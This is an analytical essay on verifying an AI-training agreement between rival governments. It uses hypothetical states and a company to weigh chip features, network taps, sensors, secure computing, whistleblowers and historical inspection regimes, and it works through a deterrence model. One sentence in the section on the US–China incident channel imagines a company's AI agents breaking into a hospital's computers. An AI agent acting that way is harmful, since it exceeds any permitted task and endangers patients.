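*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why checking companies under an agreement between rival governments is an unusual problem for computer security. An inspector can normally trust at least one of the companies involved in a computer system, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. Under an agreement between rivals, the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and developer may all deceive the inspector together on their government's orders.

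Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at AAL-3, their second-highest assurance level, could miss this kind of collusion, because that level assumes at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4, the "treaty-grade" level, does not rely on that assumption. Its separate audit teams would share no dependencies, so one corrupt supplier couldn't mislead them all. Cryptographic records would reveal later changes, and friendly hackers would attack the monitoring system to test it.

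The paper suggests that AAL-4 could be used for cooperation between the United States and China. According to the paper, governments would probably have to take part, and the auditors might need security clearances and might come from more than one country. This would look more like an inspection regime run by two governments than a private audit.

Even if Belmark found a breach, it might not know whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report any breach they discover. If Belmark's inspectors found one that Astria had not reported, they could suspect that Astria was involved, but it might also be that nobody in Astria had noticed the breach.

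### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks. In Larkfield's case, Belmark would need to confirm that:

- Larkfield has described its large training runs truthfully.
- The runs it has described obey the rule.
- Its known data centres have not done other large jobs in secret.
- Neither Larkfield nor Astria has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many small sites.

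A "large" job here is one that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would require more precise methods and might intrude on ordinary people's computers.

None of the four tasks involves checking whether a spy could copy Larkfield's weights. Baker and colleagues do not try to verify a company's cybersecurity or ownership, although they think some of their methods would help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would cover more of this by requiring audits of developers' models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

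### The proposed methods

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on AI chips | The code and data that a chip used | Some features are on sale, but are probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | The data that passes between machines | Mostly designs |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and other signs of activity | Usable for rough estimates of total activity |
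| Secure computing | The answer to an agreed question about secret data | Usable on a small scale for less sensitive data |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that employees know about | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies can find | Already in use |

"Ready" here refers only to the technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical methods for enforcing AI agreements, does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which might lead a government to refuse even a device that works perfectly.

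**Features on the chips.** An AI chip can be built to start up only with approved software, then sign a certificate stating which code and data it used. This would give Belmark the most detailed evidence of any method, but only if Belmark trusted the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Security features also have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies.

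Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Under some proposals, chips would count their own operations so that inspectors could tell how large a training run was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. It cites an estimate that a counter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies began development in January 2027, counters would become widespread some time between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

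**Taps and sensors.** Separate devices avoid some of these problems because companies could attach them to existing chips. The devices also don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so Astria and Belmark could make them together in an older factory. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between machines, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the work Larkfield has declared. A sensor measures something like electricity use, which inspectors use to estimate how heavily the chips have been used.

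The main weakness of sensors is imprecision. Suppose Larkfield runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 216 million chip-hours. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, Larkfield could hide 10.8 million chip-hours, which is enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period and to count as a violation. Power use also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work.

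Taps produce more detailed evidence, but the strongest versions need changes to the equipment that connects the chips. Complete coverage might require millions of devices, one for every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a more modest design, with a single gateway where a data centre connects to the outside world. This would be easier to install but would not record what the chips send one another inside the building.

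Researchers disagree about how soon separate devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install some of them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems in both making the equipment and analysing the data. The more cautious view seems right for a treaty, since a device that works in a friendly laboratory could still fail against a government trying to fool it. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a broader range.

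**Secure computing.** Harack and colleagues describe a way to test Larkfield's model without showing it to Belmark:

1. When training ends, Larkfield gives Belmark a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Belmark can't work out the weights from the string, but changing even one number in them would produce a different string.
2. Larkfield later sends the weights, encrypted, to a data centre that both countries have inspected and guard together.
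3. Machines there calculate the string again. If it matches, Larkfield has supplied the same weights and not a harmless substitute.
4. The machines run tests using software that both countries have read. Belmark can keep its test questions secret.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The matching string does not prove that Larkfield disclosed its most powerful model. Belmark would need evidence of that from the machines that did the training, so secure computing has to work alongside chip features or taps. Someone with physical access to the machines might also break their protections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study, says the technique already works on a limited scale for data that isn't very sensitive. Harack and colleagues think that rivals cannot yet verify rules on work in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

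A secret training run needs staff, and any of them might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could read some of what Larkfield had told the inspectors, report any false statements and meet the inspectors regularly in person. The programme could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Inspectors could also interview many employees, asking them the same agreed questions and looking for contradictions.

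These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Astria could give the secret work to a small, loyal group and watch it closely. AI may also reduce the number of people needed for a training run.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without Larkfield's cooperation. A third country with weak agencies could rely on two rivals to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. But agencies often can't show their evidence without exposing a source, so they may struggle to convince anyone else. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying could supply reliable, continuous detail about all the work in a rival's data centres.

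**Hidden data centres.** The devices don't help at a site where nobody has installed them. Inspectors could look for unusual heat in satellite images, or track a random sample of chips from the factory to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. The paper describes this method as novel, and export controls as a chance to test such techniques before an AI agreement depends on them.

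### The arithmetic of combined methods

No single method is reliable enough, so most proposals combine several. Suppose staff interviews have a 30 per cent chance of revealing a secret training run, sensors 40 per cent and taps 50 per cent. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss the run is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 79 per cent.

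That result depends on the methods having no weakness in common. Suppose inspectors install their devices and interview staff only at the sites on Larkfield's list, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the secret run is somewhere else. If it is, all three methods fail, so the overall chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 79 per cent, or about 63 per cent.

Overlap between methods can reduce the benefit of combining them, even if each method's chance of detection stays the same. If the interviews and sensors reveal only runs that the taps would also reveal, the total chance remains 50 per cent. Belmark should therefore prefer methods that fail for different reasons. Two devices from the same factory may share a flaw, but a faulty power meter is unlikely to affect whether an employee discloses a run in an interview.

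A government that wants to cheat can also choose where to do it. If Belmark had a 79 per cent chance of finding a secret run at a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, Astria would probably build the hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest task, although they warn that several small violations might add up to a large one.

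Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three methods wrongly signals a breach in 5 per cent of inspections, and the errors are independent, an honest Larkfield would face at least one false accusation in about 14 per cent of inspections.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

A less intrusive plan would have each government inspect its own companies while an international body checked that government. Haydn Belfield proposes such a body, an International AI Agency, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier developers, such as duties to report large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes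 certifying jurisdictions.

Aviation offers a partial precedent for checking companies under an international agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee airlines and aircraft. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a way of fixing the problems they find. They do not certify each airline. The United States runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, and restricts new services by airlines from countries that fail.

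This approach needs far fewer international inspectors and exposes fewer company secrets. Belmark might learn that Astria's regulator had skilled staff, a sufficient budget and the power to stop a training run, without anyone from abroad entering Larkfield. That would be useful evidence for allies worried about poor vetting.

This approach leaves out the most important question for rivals, which is whether the other government has a secret project of its own. Aviation audits work well partly because governments do not want their own aircraft to crash, but Astria might want a secret model. Its regulator could inspect every company thoroughly and never learn of a government project. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show others its laws, and even cases where it enforced them, but would struggle to prove that it was not secretly breaking those laws.

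Nuclear safeguards deal with this by adding international inspections to national systems. Governments keep accounts of their nuclear material and declare where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the sites to measure material, check seals and cameras, and compare buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

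The IAEA's methods suit chips better than software. Inspectors can count chips much as they count containers of uranium, but the same chips can run a weather forecast and then train a forbidden model. Ansari thinks AI inspectors should copy the IAEA's standard of evidence, which requires equipment to reveal tampering but not to make it impossible. That seems sensible, since a seal that shows it has been broken is easier to build than an unbreakable one.

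Belfield's plan would also have the agency try out its own audits and inspections of data centres, after monitoring national systems. A related agreement would register advanced chips, follow them from owner to owner and inspect random samples.

The threat to withhold chips is strongest while few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Ansari warns that the supply chain may be growing less concentrated about as fast as engineers can develop the most useful verification methods. The threat would also do little to a rival that can make good enough chips itself.

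### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer model for AI because inspectors have to visit private companies that have done nothing wrong. Many ordinary products share ingredients with weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers commercial plants as well as military sites. Governments declare the relevant plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends international inspectors to check that the declarations are accurate and that the plants are not making or diverting banned chemicals.

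A company might reasonably fear that an inspector will learn its recipes. The convention's answer is managed access, a set of rules under which inspectors can settle an agreed question while the site hides unrelated secrets. The host may:

- remove confidential papers from offices
- cover sensitive equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or traces of them
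- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them

A host that restricts access still has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. For example, a company that won't open a room because the machinery inside is secret might let inspectors test the waste that comes out.

The fullest version of these rules applies to challenge inspections, in which one country demands a short-notice inspection of any site in another. Routine visits to declared plants show that companies can tolerate foreign inspectors, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence about how managed access would work during a serious accusation of cheating.

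Harack and colleagues say that governments would not accept the convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades.

### What carries over to software

The most useful idea for AI is for the governments to agree beforehand on the question a check will answer. A chemist can test a sample for nerve agent without learning what else is in it. Similarly, a program could test whether Larkfield used more than 10²⁷ operations and report only "yes" or "no".

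Inspectors could also use random selection here, choosing a few short stretches of a long training run and having trusted machines repeat them to check whether the results match those Larkfield declared. Larkfield would not know in advance which stretches would be chosen, so it would have to keep honest records of the whole run. It might still invent records that passed, and researchers are working on further tests to catch this.

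Hiding the equipment works less well at a data centre than at a chemical plant. An inspector at a chemical plant can still learn a lot from the tanks and pipes after the company has logged off its computers, but at a data centre almost all the evidence is in the computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a person standing next to a machine can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors could walk through Larkfield's data centre and count the racks without learning whether the company had broken the rule.

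Software also leaves less evidence than chemicals do. A banned chemical may leave traces on a pipe after a company removes the main supply, but Larkfield could delete a model or move it to another country within hours. Inspectors who arrived a week later might find the same machines doing permitted work. They would therefore need records made during training that Larkfield couldn't secretly alter.

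### When inspection exposes secrets

Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal something that helps an enemy. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather trade secrets from the biotechnology industry.

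AI has the same problem in a more direct form, because several of the proposed methods conflict with the defences that protect model weights:

- A tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. RAND's SL4 tells developers to keep weights protected even while the model is running.
- A whistleblower programme invites staff to tell foreigners about their employer. Staff vetting is meant to keep out people who might do that, so the better Astria vets Larkfield's engineers, the fewer whistleblowers Belmark can expect.
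- National intelligence works best against a company with poor security. If Larkfield reached SL5, Belmark's spies would find it much harder to check whether Larkfield was obeying the agreement.

Better security could protect Larkfield from theft but make it harder for a rival government to trust, because the rival's spies could collect less evidence. Cooperative methods would have to replace some of what was lost.

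Secure computing comes closest to a solution because so little information leaves the shared data centre. A one-terabyte model contains about 8 trillion bits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. At 1,000 answers a day, Belmark would need about 22 million years to extract the whole model. But the data centre would hold another copy of the weights, and perhaps those of every leading developer in both countries, which would make it one of the most attractive targets in the world. Each side would also have to trust its own guards not to take bribes.

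Training methods would be harder to protect because, as Harack and colleagues observe, an inspector's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. They suggest barring inspectors for some years from working for a government or a leading AI company. The most extreme option, which they call unworkable in most cases, is to keep inspectors in isolation for years after they see the most sensitive material. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and then have their memories erased, but both governments would first have to trust the AI.

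The inspection equipment could also be used for spying. Astria might fear that Belmark's taps would send data home or shut down Larkfield's chips in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden parts. Larkfield could also keep the devices off the internet and limit how much information leaves them. An international body might be easier to trust than Belmark's own inspectors, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. As a compromise, Belmark could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

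Some secrets may be less important than governments think. Armed forces may not want a rival to know where their AI chips are, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could also make future inspections easier before any agreement by keeping AI data centres off sites with advanced military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. If Larkfield's machines were on an Astrian air base, Astria would have a good reason to keep inspectors out even if Larkfield had followed every rule.

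## When verification can keep an agreement going

Even good inspections will miss some cheating, so an agreement between Astria and Belmark would last only if each government expected to do better by keeping it than by secretly breaking it. A simple model from game theory shows how likely detection has to be for this to hold. The required probability depends heavily on things inspectors can't change.

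### How much detection is enough

Each year, Astria can obey the ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations or secretly break it. Five numbers affect its choice:

- c is what Astria gains in a year when both countries keep the agreement.
- h is what it gains in a year when it cheats and Belmark doesn't notice.
- d is what it gains in a year after the agreement has collapsed.
- p is the chance that Belmark detects cheating in any one year.
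- δ (delta) is the weight Astria puts on next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now.

Assume that Belmark abandons the agreement for good if it catches Astria. By cheating for one year, Astria gains an extra h − c. But it runs a risk, p, of losing c − d in every later year. Since each year counts δ times as much as the one before, that loss is worth δ(c − d)/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the agreement pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

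p × δ(c − d)/(1 − δ) ≥ h − c

or, rearranged,

p ≥ (1 − δ)(h − c) / (δ(c − d)).

Suppose c = 3, h = 5 and d = 1. Astria gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a year if the agreement collapses. At δ = 0.9, those losses are worth 18 today, so Belmark needs an 11 per cent chance (2/18) of catching Astria to deter it from cheating. At δ = 0.6, the losses are worth 3 and the required chance rises to 67 per cent. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection would not deter Astria.

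These payoffs are invented, so the percentages don't predict how a real government would behave, but they do show how steeply the requirement rises when a government cares less about the future.

### Why a decisive lead makes agreements fragile

A patient government can still have a low δ, because δ also depends on how likely the agreement is to matter next year. Suppose Astria thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that a breakthrough will make the agreement irrelevant, regardless of who has complied. Its δ then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6, and the detection rate Belmark needs rises from 11 to 67 per cent.

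The problem is worse if Astria expects cheating to give it a decisive lead, one so large that Belmark could never catch up or retaliate effectively. If that prospect raised h from 5 to 15, Belmark would need a 67 per cent chance of detection even at δ = 0.9. Belmark's threat to abandon the agreement might also stop deterring Astria. If Astria were already far ahead, it could do better after the agreement collapsed than under it, and then even certain detection would not deter it.

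Belmark can work all this out too, and may cheat because it fears the other side will cheat first. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if a secret training run brings only slow, modest gains. This is a reason to set the limit on training runs well below the size that might produce a decisive lead, so that inspectors have time to find a breach before the violator benefits from it.

### The cost of false alarms

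Inspectors can also accuse a country that has done nothing wrong. Let f be the yearly chance that a false alarm ends the agreement while Astria is keeping it. Compared with a collapse today, keeping the agreement is now worth (c − d)/(1 − δ + δf), and cheating every year is worth (h − d)/(1 − δ + δp). Keeping it pays if

(1 − δ + δp)/(1 − δ + δf) ≥ (h − d)/(c − d).

False alarms make honesty less valuable, because Astria may lose the agreement anyway. With the same payoffs as before, the required chance of detection is:

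| False alarms per year | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 67% |
| 5% | 21% | 77% |
| 14% | 40% | 95% |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate of the three combined methods in the earlier example. Those methods had a 79 per cent chance of revealing a secret run, so with one inspection a year they would be good enough to keep the agreement going at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.6.

Even with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, an agreement that both sides kept would have only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Belmark would be wise to ask for an explanation before walking out, although if Astria had broken the agreement, it could use the extra time to hide the evidence.

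### What the model leaves out

In the model, Astria decides whether to cheat, but Larkfield might break the rule without telling its government. Larkfield could make a fortune from a secret AI model while suffering only a small part of the harm if the agreement collapsed. Belmark's threat is aimed at Astria, so Astria would have to deter Larkfield with inspections and penalties of its own. Belmark would also have to decide how to treat a breach that Astria found, reported and punished. If Belmark left the agreement anyway, Astria would have a good reason to hide the next one.

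Detection may also come late. Suppose a secret project takes three years and Belmark has one chance to discover it, at the end. In present value at δ = 0.9, Astria gains 5.4 from the three years of cheating and loses 14.6 if the agreement then collapses. To deter the project, Belmark needs a 37 per cent chance of catching it. Even if Belmark does catch it, Astria will already have the model.

Finally, Belmark might detect a breach and do nothing. Ending the agreement would hurt Belmark too, so its leaders may prefer to accept an unlikely excuse. If Astria thinks there is an even chance that Belmark will act on a breach it detects, the required chance of detection doubles from 11 to 22 per cent. A government that relies on someone else's inspectors may find it especially hard to act. By contrast, foreign regulators were able to ground the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did.

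### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Detecting violations is useless if nobody punishes them, as a long dispute over audit firms shows. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect any firm that audits a company listed in the United States. China openly refused to let the board inspect firms there, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Detection was therefore certain, but Chinese companies kept their New York listings for years.

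In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 companies were at risk. In August 2022, with the deadline less than two years away, China signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete working papers and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive data but not copy it.

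More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access. In May 2023 it reported that inspectors had examined eight audits at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm and found serious faults in seven, where the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This doesn't mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board said high rates of faults were common in first inspections. Later that year it fined PwC's Chinese and Hong Kong firms $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

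Inspections continued in 2023, and through 2024 the board did not renew its finding that China was obstructing them. I know of no reversal since then. If the board found new obstruction, companies would face a ban after two years, because Congress shortened the period in December 2022.

The case suggests that a rival will open private companies' files to foreign inspectors if the penalty for refusing is large enough. In the model, the law lowered d for China by penalizing refusal. It also reduced doubt about whether Washington would act, because it specified the penalty and set a date.

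An AI agreement would be harder for two reasons. China wanted access to American investors, and the United States could take that away with fairly little harm to itself. A government that wanted to punish secret AI training might have nothing comparable to withhold. Companies could also leave the American market to avoid inspection. Two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their auditors may have held papers that Beijing did not want foreigners to read. If an AI agreement let governments withdraw their most sensitive projects in the same way, inspectors would see only the companies with the least to hide.

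### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a huge weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. From 1995, the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared certain laboratories and production plants, inspectors would have visited some of them at random, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach.

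On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes to its wording would not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, and would expose biotechnology companies' secrets and American research into defences against biological weapons. The American drug industry had opposed random visits. Many other governments, including European allies, had been willing to continue with the text, but the negotiations collapsed.

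The objections correspond closely to terms in the model. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a plant can be cleaned before inspectors arrive, so p would have been low. Honest laboratories could easily have looked suspicious, so f might have been high. Inspections would also have reduced the value of keeping the agreement by putting companies' secrets at risk every year. If that risk lowered c from 3 to 2.5 in the earlier example, the required detection would rise from 11 to 19 per cent, even though inspectors were likely to be bad at detecting violations.

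Supporters reasonably replied that occasional visits would make a large secret programme more difficult and expensive, even if inspectors missed a small one. The draft also gave hosts a lot of control over what visitors could see. This protected companies and reassured industry, but it gave critics another argument because the visits were less likely to reveal anything.

Commercial secrecy only partly explains the failure. Chemical companies had accepted inspections a few years earlier, and the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control in general. But AI resembles biology more than chemistry in one important way, because forbidden work in either field leaves very little physical trace.

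### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI, so for now they have nothing to verify. But on 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that its vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, then met in Washington. According to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement said "in November". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two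 countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. In the model, a call that settled this would reduce false alarms. But governments can't report incidents that companies don't tell them about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident, which the published statements don't answer.

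Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

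It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, as there is no known public confirmation or account of it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. The White House might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but neither government is known to have said so.

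There is also no public sign that the two governments have discussed the security of AI companies or ways to verify an agreement. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the November talks would cover how to grade risks, how to report incidents and how to involve more countries. It also said there should be some way to deal with a country that fails to report, which is the closest any of these accounts comes to discussing enforcement. The plan to exchange testing methods concerns models, not the security of the companies that build them.

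Trump and Xi seem not to have discussed company security even when they had an obvious occasion to. Spying allegations had just led the head of the chip maker Nvidia to resign, but Bessent said the allegations did not come up when the two leaders met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Officials may have said more in private.

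The most specific result from Shenzhen was the leaders' agreement, as described by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the model, p is close to zero. The promise might still hold if neither country wants to hand such decisions to a machine anyway. It would be much less reliable in a war, when a commander might gain a lot by acting faster than a human can.

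### Does verification create trust, or depend on it?

Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, thinks better verification tools could make agreements possible. In *AI Verification* (2026), he argues that states and companies withhold information mainly because they fear what others would do with it. Secure computing could let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets, which would remove much of the risk of exposure that helped defeat the biological weapons protocol. Harack thinks current secure computing is probably good enough for commercial models, though perhaps not for state secrets.

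Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also think verification often has to come first. They expect each country to have a strong incentive to break an AI agreement, and cite nuclear arms control as evidence that governments may refuse to sign until they can check compliance. But they consider none of the technology for verifying AI agreements mature, and report that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. They want the American testing centre and industry to lead a consortium that would build and test the tools.

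Sceptics think the main obstacle is what governments want. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals who need arms control are usually too hostile to achieve it, while countries friendly enough to achieve it have little need of it. Something similar may be true of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. VOA reported that he thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

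Neither historical case fully supports either side. American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms because Congress changed the consequences of refusing, without any new inspection technology. That favours the sceptics, although it also shows that a government can deliberately change a rival's interests. The biological weapons protocol is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the United States rejected its inspections even though it had given up such weapons decades earlier and wanted others to do the same.

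In the model, verification makes a difference only when h falls in a middle range. With c = 3 and d = 1, a government with δ = 0.9 has no reason to cheat if h is below 3, and no amount of detection will stop it if h is above 21. Between those values, the agreement's survival can depend on the quality of inspection. At δ = 0.6, the range is only 3 to 6. This suggests that verification tools are most useful to governments that are tempted to cheat but still value the future of the agreement, and much less useful in a race that both sides expect to end soon.

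Governments can move into or out of that range faster than engineers can build verification tools. A serious accident might persuade Washington and Beijing within weeks to seek a limit on AI training, and they would have to rely on whatever verification methods already worked.
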